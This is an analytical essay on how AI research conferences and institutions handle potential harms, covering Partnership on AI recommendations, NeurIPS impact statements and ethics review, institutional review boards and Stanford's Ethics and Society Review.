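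Even a precise figure is only a rough guide to who could copy the work. Somebody who has only the paper also needs training data and skill, and may fail a few times. But if the group publishes the model's weights, nobody has to train it again. Most of the deepfake generators that Hawkins and colleagues found were small modifications of published models. Their makers needed as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is a far lower barrier than 1,344 processor-hours.

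Once a model is published, the amount of computing needed to adapt it matters more than the amount used to train it. The white paper's only recommendation on computing is to disclose how much the research used. The Partnership's list of questions for researchers, on its project page, is better on this point because it covers the computing needed for each way somebody could modify the system.

NeurIPS now asks authors what type of processor they used, how much computing each experiment took, what they estimate the total to be, and whether the whole project needed more computing than the paper reports. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), for example, lists the types of processor, approximate running times, processor-hours for training and fees paid for outside services, and discloses that its total leaves out preliminary experiments. Those experiments add to the environmental impact but make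 little difference to misuse, because someone copying the work can skip them.

Many papers disclose much less. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) checked 240 papers on language processing that named their processors. Only 92 gave any indication of how much computing they had done, and readers generally could not convert this into hours without further assumptions. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), only 12 of 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights state how much computing was used. For most of these models, outsiders would have to guess the cost of building a similar one.

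### When a small advance matters

Now suppose a second group makes the face-swapping model fast enough for live video calls. Experts might consider this routine engineering, so under the rule of proportionality the group could write two sentences about risks and cite the first paper. But a fraudster could now pose as somebody's daughter on a call and answer questions.

In a footnote, the Partnership acknowledged that an incremental improvement to a technology already known to be harmful could push it "past a tipping point" and into widespread use. It preferred to leave such cases to a separate review of risky papers, since authors would add little by listing familiar harms again. It made an exception for work that makes a technology vastly more scalable, where it said authors should discuss that change in particular.

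The exception is sensible, but it exposes an ambiguity in the rule. The Partnership sometimes measures a contribution by its scientific novelty and sometimes by what it lets people do. Live face-swapping has little scientific novelty but gives people a significant new ability. The rule works only if authors go by what people can newly do. The separate review is not a dependable backup, because somebody must first notice that the paper needs it, and a short statement that cites earlier work gives a busy reviewer no reason to look more closely.

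### Talking about consequences during the project

The Partnership also wanted researchers to routinely discuss the consequences of their work, starting early, when a project is easiest to change. This was not normal practice at most institutions. The Partnership suggested that researchers hold seminars about the possible effects of their projects, ask colleagues and supervisors what effects they foresee, and work with people from other disciplines. They could also try design fiction, in which people imagine a future product in detail to think about what life with it would be like.

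If the face-swapping group had held such a discussion before training its model, it might have decided to put a hidden mark in every video or to develop a detector alongside the model. Repeated discussion also guards against a danger the Partnership saw in its own proposals, which is that researchers who assess their work once may believe they have found every risk and stop looking.

The Partnership's project page lists several dozen questions to prompt discussion. Some are deliberately dramatic, such as one in which researchers picture an assistant coming to their desk two weeks after publication with a look of shock and dread. The table paraphrases some of the more practical questions, with answers the face-swapping group might give.

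| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who might misuse the work, and do they have the resources? | Blackmailers, fraudsters and abusive former partners. Many could pay $2,700, and more could adapt a published model. |
| How soon would another group make the same discovery? | Probably within a year, because several are working on it. |
| Why might you regret publishing, a year from now? | Pupils had used the model to humiliate classmates. |
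| Why might you regret not publishing? | A company released a similar model, and nobody had built a detector for it. |
| Which people would it harm most? | Women, judging by existing deepfakes, and people who know little about AI and are easier to fool. |
| Whom should you tell before release? | Researchers who work on detection, and perhaps video platforms. |
| Could you release only part of it? | Publish the paper and a detector, keep the weights, and let film studios use the model through a website. |

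These answers would probably change the group's plans, though they don't settle whether it should publish. The group has a good reason to withhold the weights because many people could misuse them. A rival is likely to catch up within a year, so the group should use that time to help people who build detectors.

The method depends on which risks the participants can imagine, and the Partnership admitted that researchers are rarely trained in risk assessment. A group of engineers could answer every question sincerely and still not think of abusive former partners. Inviting people from other fields is therefore probably the Partnership's most valuable suggestion, though it also takes the most effort.

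### What peer reviewers would judge

The Partnership wanted peer review to cover how a paper discusses the potential consequences of its research. Conferences and journals could require a broader impact statement, ask for supplementary material or let authors discuss consequences anywhere in the paper. Reviewers would look at the discussion's breadth, depth, quality, relevance and citations. If the discussion was inadequate, they would tell the authors and consider that when assessing the paper.

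Reviewers would not decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish. A reviewer who found the face-swapping model alarming but thought its authors had discussed the dangers very well should give them credit for the discussion and refer the paper to the separate review. A harmless paper could lose credit for a careless discussion. Authors therefore would not hurt their chances with reviewers by being frank about the dangers.

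The Partnership's comparison with checking whether authors know the earlier literature is only partly right. An experienced reviewer knows which earlier papers a submission should cite, but in 2021 few reviewers had a similar sense of what a good discussion of consequences contained. The Partnership expected standards to develop with practice and supported calls for conferences to publish good examples. It also noted that non-native English speakers may struggle to express subtle ethical points, so reviewers may partly judge a researcher's English when they mean to judge the depth of the discussion.

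NeurIPS has adopted the general aim of this recommendation more than its specifics. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors should generally be rewarded rather than punished for being open about negative effects on society, and encourages reviewers to mention important points that are missing. But the general criteria that NeurIPS (2026) gives reviewers are quality, clarity, significance and originality, and none of them covers how well authors have considered those effects. Under significance, reviewers consider whether others are likely to use the work. The face-swapping paper could score well on significance because so many people would want the model, including people who would misuse it.

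### Could the disclosures backfire?

Some researchers feared that discussing possible misuse would give a "roadmap" to people who want to cause harm. The Partnership acknowledged that such a discussion could be an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. It suggested that authors could submit the full discussion for review and remove the dangerous parts before publication.

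How much a warning helps wrongdoers depends on whether they lack ideas or resources, a question the Partnership had raised on its project page. People who make deepfakes plainly do not lack ideas, and a warning about blackmail would teach blackmailers nothing. A warning is riskier when the misuse is not obvious, for instance if the developers of a drug-design program notice that it is also good at finding poisons. Practical details can also help an attacker more than a general warning does. A reader who learns that training the face-swapping model cost only $2,700 knows that copying it is affordable, though everyone else can use the same figure to judge how worried to be.

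Removing a few passages is reasonable in rare cases, but it also keeps the warning from people who could build defences. It requires a confidential way to discuss the removed text, and NeurIPS now publishes the reviews of accepted papers along with the authors' exchanges with reviewers. It also doesn't help with preprints and blog posts, which no reviewer sees before the public does. For most papers, it is better to publish the discussion of risks and leave out anything that works as an instruction.

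The Partnership also worried that authors might understate their contribution, because the rule of proportionality lets people with smaller contributions write less about risk. It did not answer this objection, but the ordinary incentives of science mostly work against understatement. Researchers need reviewers to find their work significant and original, so few would risk rejection to avoid writing an extra page. Ashurst and colleagues observed that academic life can even encourage researchers to overstate how useful their work is.

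Authors may describe the same work as a breakthrough in the introduction and a minor improvement in the discussion of risks. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two passages. Authors who write at length about the wrong risks are harder to catch. The Partnership feared that companies might dwell on minor problems to draw attention away from those connected with their main business. A reviewer who knows little about a company's plans may not notice what is missing, which is one reason the Partnership warned against judging a paper's danger only by the risks its authors list.

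## Do impact statements make researchers consider harm?

NeurIPS 2020 required authors to discuss the consequences of their work, before the Partnership on AI recommended this in 2021. Several teams have studied what authors wrote, how long they spent writing it and what happened after NeurIPS relaxed the rule.

### A small change to peer review

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed such a requirement in *It's Time to Do Something*, which first appeared as a blog post in March 2018. They belonged to an academy run by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. They thought computer scientists advertised the benefits of their inventions and ignored the harms, as if doctors wrote about treatments without mentioning side effects.

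They wanted peer reviewers to require that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable effects of the work, good and bad, and support these claims with evidence. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested including any relevant harm that the media had covered widely. They thought conferences should still publish a paper that everyone expected to do more harm than good, but that employers should consider, when hiring and promoting, whether a researcher kept choosing harmful projects. They were stricter about grants, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them.

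Hecht and colleagues expected that making researchers disclose harms would change the technology as well as the papers. For example, a researcher who has to admit that a new platform for online piecework encourages very low pay has a reason to redesign it, or at least to call for a minimum wage that covers such work. The plan depended on reviewers demanding a serious discussion of harm, and on researchers thinking about it early enough to build something different.

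The group also predicted that some authors would paste the same passage into paper after paper. It discouraged this, but argued that even boilerplate would be better than the existing situation, in which papers almost never mentioned harm.

### The 2020 requirement

NeurIPS adopted the impact statement with little enforcement. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. NeurIPS asked reviewers to check the statements and promised not to reject a paper solely because of one, but it also warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) observed in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that this left authors unsure how much the statement mattered.

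Most authors seem to have concluded that the statement mattered little. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. The great majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three quarters believed reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

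The survey was small, and Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through email lists, messaging channels and social media, so the percentages may not hold for the thousands of other authors. Two hours may also be enough, since somebody who has thought about a problem for months can describe it quickly. But authors who believe that nobody will read a statement have little reason to work hard on it.

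Some respondents were openly hostile. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", and another complained of a further burden on overworked researchers. Others said the thinking that went into a statement was the most valuable part. The name "broader impact" had led some authors to write only about benefits, and 56% of respondents thought it was the wrong way to frame the requirement. They agreed more about what would help, with 92% asking for examples of statements.

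### What the authors wrote

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers opted out in this or a similar way. The researchers counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and judged only the shorter ones by hand, so they could have missed longer statements that had no substance.

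Opting out was most common among theory papers, at 25%, and rare among applied papers, at 2%. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a face-recognition system has more obvious consequences than a proof. Three quarters of the theory papers still included some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had made it easy to opt out.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing such issues. A statement can evidently be serious research when a team assigns people to it, but most teams have no one to spare.

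Ashurst and colleagues also found that authors tended to emphasise positive impacts. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative". They called this a crude measure, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without saying so.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents into themes. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, appearing in 30% of statements, and authors often presented it as good in itself without explaining who would gain. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs and the media in about 6% each. Nearly two thirds mentioned somebody who might be affected, though sometimes as vaguely as "healthcare", and only about 10% addressed when effects might occur.

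Some authors described only benefits, and some added a brief caveat at the end, for example that any method of this type might have military uses. Others copied the sentence NeurIPS had suggested for work with no foreseeable consequences. Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to produce boilerplate.

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) looked more closely at 35 papers that were available before the conference. It found that some authors treated only war or mass disaster as harm, some put all the blame on future users, and some used the statement to promote their work. In better statements, authors admitted uncertainty, considered several groups of people or questioned their own safeguards. In one, the authors noted that their method could take work away from people paid to label data online. Boyarskaya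 and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurred, and some authors may have revised their statements before final publication.

### From statement to checklist

In 2021 the new NeurIPS chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a paper checklist, because authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist covers reproducibility and research ethics as well as effects on society. It specifies negative effects, which removed the confusion over "broader impact".

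| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What authors had to include | A separate statement | A completed checklist; a discussion of harm was encouraged |
| Effects to discuss | Good and bad | Bad |
| Space | Outside the page limit | Within the page limit, which grew by one page to fit all the new requirements |
| Rejection | Not solely because of the statement | Not for leaving out the discussion, but possible on ethical grounds |

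Far fewer authors wrote about consequences under the new rules. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9% of the total. The year before, about 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt at one. Liu and colleagues used a program that searched for phrases such as "societal impact". They checked only a dozen of the papers it had passed over and found no such discussion in them, but the program would have had to miss a great many papers to explain such a drop. Most authors had apparently written a statement in 2020 because they had to, although the competition for space in 2021 may also have discouraged some.

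Researchers who still volunteered a discussion did not always focus on harm. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 discussions and found that 36% covered benefits, although NeurIPS had now asked about harm. Many attributed the danger to how others might use the work, with 14% mentioning malicious users and 18% warning about applying the method in the wrong setting. Only 26 of the 231 proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five carried one out. One of these five had developed a more efficient method of computation to limit the environmental impact of training, which the researchers might well have wanted to do anyway.

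Some authors argued that their paper shared the risks of its subfield and added no new ones. The Partnership's rule of proportionality allows a similar argument for familiar risks. But Liu and colleagues found that authors also used the argument to disclaim responsibility for addressing these risks. If every paper on face recognition refers readers to the rest of the field, nobody has to deal with surveillance. Liu and colleagues recommended that authors start with the harms specific to their paper and then discuss the shared ones, even at the risk of repetition.

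### Did anybody change their research?

These studies cover published statements, which are weak evidence of what researchers decided. A researcher who drops a project after thinking about its dangers publishes no paper, so the best possible result of the requirement would not appear in any collection of statements. A researcher who redesigns a system may describe only the final version. Someone who has hardly thought about harm can still write a respectable paragraph, especially now that chatbots can draft one.

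The 2020 requirement also came too late to affect many of the papers it covered. Nanayakkara and colleagues noted that much of the work was well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement. They suggested interviewing researchers and following the statements over several years to see whether later projects changed.

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) draws on interviews from the summer of 2023 with 25 researchers who had experience in company laboratories. Sixteen said they started thinking about the impact statement only when the paper deadline was close. All but two confused effects on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. Even some who worked on responsible AI made this mistake, three years after NeurIPS introduced its requirement.

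A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly reports that computer scientists usually consider bad outcomes in hindsight, for example when a conference asks for an ethics statement, and that by then they cannot change course.

Some of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed had thought about harm but kept quiet. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm worried about how people under 18 might misuse it, but did not raise this because the manager was excited about the project. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from telling managers about possible harms. Others did not know whether their company would use their work in a product, or had no say in how. Requiring an impact statement would not protect these researchers' jobs or give them a say in how their company uses their work.

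Better guidance may help with the problems that are not about power. Deng and colleagues developed a 16-question form that researchers can fill in and revise during a project. It lists types of people who might be affected, and asks separately about harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried it for a week on their own projects. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or further convinced them, that they should consider the possible harms of their research.

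One intern, who was building technology for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm. While filling in the form, the intern noticed unintended consequences and later told the researchers about plans to change the design. This is the most direct sign in these studies that writing about harm can alter a project, but it rests on one volunteer's stated intention. The trial had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues did not report whether the design changed.

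The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on the form, and most NeurIPS authors in the 2020 survey had also spent less than two hours. The form may therefore have worked better because of its questions and its timing. Twelve of the 15 projects were still under way and not yet being written up. But only seven interns agreed that they would use the form again. Several found it too long, and one said it would be worth doing if the team planned to discuss the answers at a meeting.

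Asking earlier also has a drawback. Boyarskaya and colleagues cited a dilemma described by the technology scholar David Collingridge: people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they see the effects, changing it has become difficult and expensive. A single statement at the end of a project comes when researchers know most about their system but are least able to change it. They therefore need to return to the question as the project develops, as the Partnership also recommended.

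### Is a poor statement better than none?

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) set out the arguments for and against requiring impact statements in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. One argument in favour is that researchers know the technical limits of their work and may notice a risk before outsiders do, which would give governments and other researchers more time to respond. A large collection of statements could also show where the field agrees about a risk and where it needs a public debate. Researchers who regularly have to think about consequences may also eventually choose different projects.

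The evidence for these benefits is uneven. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors had reflected seriously and many recognised the same issues, such as privacy and fairness. They did not report similar evidence that statements had given early warning of a danger or led anybody to act. The issues authors mentioned most were already well known, so a government official who read all 1,898 statements would have learned more about AI researchers' concerns than about new risks.

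The best-supported objection is that impact statements become a box-ticking exercise, as the short statements, copied sentences and rush before the deadline suggest. Prunkl and colleagues feared that a separate section would make ethics look like something to add once the real work was finished. The UK's research funding body had already dropped a compulsory impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout the proposal. The 2021 checklist likewise let authors discuss harm anywhere in a paper, but the discussion was optional and most authors left it out, which was the main reason box-ticking declined.

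The requirement may also have made some researchers resent the whole subject of responsible research. The 2020 survey recorded resentment, but it did not measure what the same people thought before the requirement, so it cannot show that NeurIPS changed anyone's view.

The objection about expertise is stronger. Prunkl and colleagues remarked that it is odd to expect computer scientists to assess effects on society when nobody would ask an ethicist to assess whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. They described an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects in grant applications. Most listed only minor problems, such as laboratory safety, and didn't mention future effects on society. Some later said they had felt out of their depth. But the applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.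 This suggests that researchers need help with the task more than an exemption from it. Few NeurIPS authors seem to have looked for help in 2020.

Prunkl and colleagues also warned of false reassurance, which bears on Hecht and colleagues' claim that boilerplate is better than silence. When a paper does not mention harm, readers know that nobody has assessed it, but they may think somebody has checked if the paper says that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research", as one team wrote in 2020. Boilerplate is therefore better than silence only if readers recognise it, which specialists probably do but journalists and officials may not. The danger is plausible, but none of these studies tested how readers respond.

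Requiring authors to name at least one specific harm, or explain why they could not find any, would reduce this danger with little extra work. It would not make anyone sincere, but reviewers could check a specific claim much more easily than a general assurance.

### The rules since 2021

Other conferences followed NeurIPS, but their requests differed. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences in concrete terms. According to Deng and colleagues, ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, and ACL, the main conference on language processing, introduced similar requirements. In 2024 the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, encouraged authors to write an "adverse impact statement", on the grounds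 that research on ethics can also do harm.

The 2018 proposal and the 2020 requirement came before the Partnership's white paper, which drew on them, so the white paper did not prompt either one. The 2021 checklist dates from the same year as the white paper, but according to Ashurst and colleagues, the chairs relied on a survey of authors, the workshop on broader impacts at the 2020 conference, similar efforts in other fields, and discussions with researchers. The Partnership had co-hosted that workshop, so it may have influenced the checklist through the event. The 2022 CVPR guidelines came after the white paper, but the conference's organisers adapted them from those of NeurIPS.

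## Who should review risky research before it is published?

In an impact statement, authors assess their own work, often in the last days before a deadline. The Partnership on AI also wanted other people to look for potential harm, first within the research team and then, if a paper still looked dangerous, on a separate panel at the conference or journal. The Partnership expected that conferences would rarely need to withhold a paper if teams dealt with risks early.

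### Review inside the research team

The Partnership on AI left the form of early review open. A laboratory could set up a formal approval process, or its leaders could regularly ask researchers what their projects might lead to. They should look more closely at work with high-stakes uses and work likely to be a major advance. The Partnership also suggested adding a social scientist to the team, consulting the communities most likely to be harmed, and holding seminars in which some researchers think up everything that could go wrong and others think up remedies. If a serious risk emerged, leaders would help the researchers redirect the project.

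Some of the failures the Partnership hoped to prevent had embarrassed large institutions. Microsoft suspended its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after launch, because it had picked up abusive language from users. MIT apologised for and withdrew a collection of images whose labels included derogatory slurs. Neither problem was hard to imagine beforehand, so an hour's discussion might well have been enough to catch them.

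Universities generally had no process for reviewing the effects of research on society. Some companies had one but rarely published the details, so outsiders could not tell what the reviewers considered or when in a project they met. The Partnership asked leaders to publish their procedures so that laboratories could learn from one another. It accepted that informal reviews would miss some risks, but thought they would give people practice and show what a stricter system would need.

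This arrangement is weak because the leader who runs the review usually wants the project to go ahead. Researchers know this, and the Partnership noted that they might fear losing funding, having a paper rejected, facing a public backlash, or being delayed while somebody else publishes first if they pointed out a danger. It therefore asked leaders to support and commend people who raise such problems. Praise would probably help a junior researcher who is unsure whether the boss wants to hear about misuse, but it would do less for the researchers who told Deng and colleagues that layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged them from speaking up. The Partnership proposed no rule to protect researchers whose leaders ignore its advice.

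### Why candour needs a separate panel

Suppose two groups submit papers on equally dangerous face-swapping models to a conference. One paper describes in detail how people could use the model for blackmail and fraud, and the other mentions only its use by film studios. If the conference rejects papers for the risks they disclose, it will reject the first paper and publish the second. The first group will then have a reason to leave the risks out of its next paper.

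This is why the Partnership wanted peer reviewers to judge only the discussion of risks, and a separate panel to judge the risks themselves. The panel would have to look for risks on its own, because the researchers might have missed some or left them out. It would consider papers that were otherwise good enough to accept and look for a way to publish them in some form, for example without certain details.

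The two tasks also need different knowledge. A machine-learning researcher can tell whether a face-swapping method works, but a lawyer or someone who supports harassment victims may know more about how people will use it.

The separation cannot be complete, however, because somebody has to choose which papers the panel sees. Peer reviewers are more likely to refer a paper that discusses blackmail at length than one that discusses film studios, so candid authors may face an extra review that others avoid. A conference could reduce this disadvantage by selecting papers by subject, regardless of what the authors wrote about risk.

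### What institutional review boards leave out

Universities already have ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, trace them to the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The boards therefore protect the people who take part in a study. Under US rules, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". It may ask whether people agreed to be photographed for a face-recognition system, but not what a repressive government could do with the finished system.

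Most AI projects do not get even that much attention, because review boards such as Stanford University's do not count a project about an algorithm as research on human subjects. The Partnership also found that US rules do not require a board to approve privately funded research, which includes much AI research, and that they exempt second-hand data, which researchers often use to train models. Other countries run their boards differently. When authors' use of boards became an issue at NeurIPS in 2022, the organisers decided not to require approval because access to a board varies so much between countries.

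Other fields have the same gap. The editors of a political science journal warned in *Notes from the Editors* that board approval does not ensure that research is ethical, because boards do not ask whether a study might affect a wider community or a political outcome. Some institutions have voluntarily gone further. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review in 2013 that also considers communities and societies, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this broader view as rare.

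### The NeurIPS ethics review

NeurIPS piloted its own ethics review in 2020, a year before the white paper, by asking ethics advisers about papers that were likely to be accepted. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The organisers expanded the process in 2021 and described the results in unusual detail in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021).

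An ordinary reviewer who saw an ethical problem ticked a box and chose the kind of expertise needed to assess it. An algorithm then assigned the paper to two of the 105 ethics reviewers, many of whom came from outside machine learning. These two posted comments, and the authors and the other reviewers could respond. If a problem was serious, the heads of the conference and of the ethics review decided together what to do.

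Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The most common concerns were harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47). The volunteers' expertise was not a very good match for the concerns raised. Ninety-two of them knew about bias and fairness, a concern in 34 papers, but only 13 knew about legal questions, which came up in 28.

The NeurIPS organisers wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive", so they had ethics reviewers read every flagged paper, including those with little chance of acceptance. The Partnership would have reserved its panel for papers that had otherwise passed. Ethics reviewers also joined the committee already discussing the paper, so NeurIPS did not separate the assessment of scientific merit from that of risk as strictly as the Partnership wanted.

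The ethics reviewers usually asked only for a fuller discussion of the problem. Sometimes they wanted new experiments, a different dataset or restrictions on who could get the data or code. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one paper from the main programme on ethical grounds, because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

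The reviewers found many kinds of problem. Some authors had attacked publicly available systems without properly warning the organisations responsible before publication. Others had built face or voice generators without considering that they could be used to make fake content. Some had used image collections that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and others seemed to have exploited the workers who labelled their data. Using withdrawn images and exploiting workers concern how researchers work more than what others do with the results, so the NeurIPS process covered more than the Partnership's proposed panel would have.

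Bengio and colleagues reported that some authors significantly improved their papers. But authors responded to only 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%). Some may have changed their papers without replying, and others may have had nothing to answer because many reviews found no problem.

### Would another reader have flagged the same paper?

The ethics reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had an ethical problem at all. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw a problem in 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split over the remaining 26%. Yes and no answers were about equally common overall, so reviewers answering at random would have split over about half the papers. The lower rate of disagreement shows that they shared some standard, though not a precise one.

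The two reviewers agreed less about whether authors had adequately acknowledged a problem, giving different answers for about 35% of papers, compared with roughly 46% if they had answered at random in the same proportions. The Partnership wanted ordinary reviewers to judge how well authors discuss consequences, but even these volunteers, chosen for their expertise, had trouble agreeing on a simpler version of that question.

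The choice of which papers to flag was even more erratic. Several people read each submission, but 97% of the flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer. That year, NeurIPS also gave 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 of these papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, each of the first committee's 23 papers would have had a 22 in 882 chance of also being on the second committee's list. The expected overlap would then be 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, and three or more would happen by chance only about once in 50 tries. The flags therefore carried some information, although an estimate based on three papers is very rough. They were still unreliable, because 39 of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged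 would not have gone to ethics review if only the other committee had read them.

Reviewers flagged some papers by mistake, because they disliked them, thought the results were badly presented, or wanted to report plagiarism, which the ethics reviewers were not supposed to handle. These mistakes may partly explain why NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, so the lower rate does not show that the conference punished authors for ethical problems.

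Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for words connected with surveillance or with generating faces and voices, and found more papers that needed attention. They recommended doing this systematically in future. Such a search can find risky papers whether or not their authors are candid about the risks, as long as the subject reveals them. Ethics reviewers can only assess the papers they are sent, so improving the selection would probably do more good than improving the panel.

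### Ethics review from 2022 to 2026

NeurIPS kept the process and recruited more people to run it. Dataset papers, which belong to a separate programme, raised proportionally more concerns because they often involve consent, privacy or material copied from websites.

| Year | Ethics reviewers | Main-programme papers flagged | Dataset papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 105 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 10, after a late start |
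| 2022 | 128 | 362 of 10,411 (3.5%) | 112 of 447 (25.1%) |
| 2023 | 396 | 395 of 12,345 (3.2%) | 107 of 976 (11.0%) |

The 2022 paper counts come from a summary that NeurIPS (2023) labelled preliminary. In their own account, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), the organisers of that year's ethics review reported 419 main-programme papers and 81 dataset papers. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419. Reviewers had flagged more than 100 papers without explaining why, because the form had no space for an explanation. Of the dataset papers, 31 had confirmed problems, and four of these had problems severe enough for the organisers to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

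In 2023 NeurIPS required main-programme reviewers who flagged a paper to name at least one area of concern. Its ethics chairs thought the falling rate of flags showed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but requiring a reason also discourages careless flags. The new requirement may also explain part of the rise in main-programme papers flagged for bias or fairness, from 47 to 122, because in 2022 reviewers left the area blank or chose "I don't know" for 118 papers. When two committees flag such different papers, a small change in the total is weak evidence of how researchers behave.

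NeurIPS has the kind of panel the Partnership imagined, but the panel only advises. According to NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), ethics review exists mainly to give authors feedback. NeurIPS may reject a paper that grossly violates its principles, but the area chairs, who oversee the scientific reviews, make that decision on the advice of the ethics reviewers.

NeurIPS was still running its ethics review in 2026. Hyland and Moss (2026) promised in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* that the conference would not publicly label flagged papers, and that authors could choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. This policy protects authors from public suspicion over a flag that may be mistaken. But if NeurIPS rejects a paper, reviewers at the next conference to receive it may never learn of the concern.

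Other conferences run similar processes. At FAccT, reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers in 2025, most often because the authors had not mentioned approval by an ethics committee (FAccT, 2025). Reviewers can easily spot a missing approval, but they have to imagine how research might affect society. If they mostly flag what they can easily check, the review may gradually return to the questions that institutional review boards already ask.

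### What authors did after a flag

ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects, so researchers can trace what happens to those papers afterward. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found that the number of ICLR papers with ethics flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew greatly in that period. They found 446 later versions of rejected or withdrawn papers that had been flagged, and compared each with the original.

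In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing people's identities from the data, adding a safety test or restricting access. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions once the paper had been rejected.

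The 17% figure may understate or overstate the review's influence. Nishi and colleagues could not count researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, and they left out accepted papers, where a conference has the most power to insist on changes. Some authors may also have been right to change nothing, since many flags at NeurIPS turned out to be mistaken. But some of the 76 might have changed their methods without the review. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview took part, too few to establish why researchers acted as they did.

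The histories suggest why authors might ignore an ethical flag. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did. An author reading those reviews would reasonably conclude that publication depended on improving the experiments rather than making them safer.

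Nishi and colleagues proposed that authors confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the concern without seeing the old review. This would make it harder to avoid a concern by submitting the paper elsewhere, although a mistaken flag would also carry over to the author's next submission. Nishi and colleagues also proposed that authors submit their plans for ethics review before they could submit a full paper.

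### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tried reviewing research at that earlier stage. In 2020 it created the Ethics and Society Review, working with a large AI grant programme at its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Researchers had to complete the review before they could receive money from the programme. Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, tied it to funding because university researchers nearly always need money, while most of their AI projects never go before an institutional review board.

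Applicants wrote a statement of at least a page describing the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then had to state principles that anybody in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how they had built the principles into their own project. The organisers added this second part because early applicants had named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

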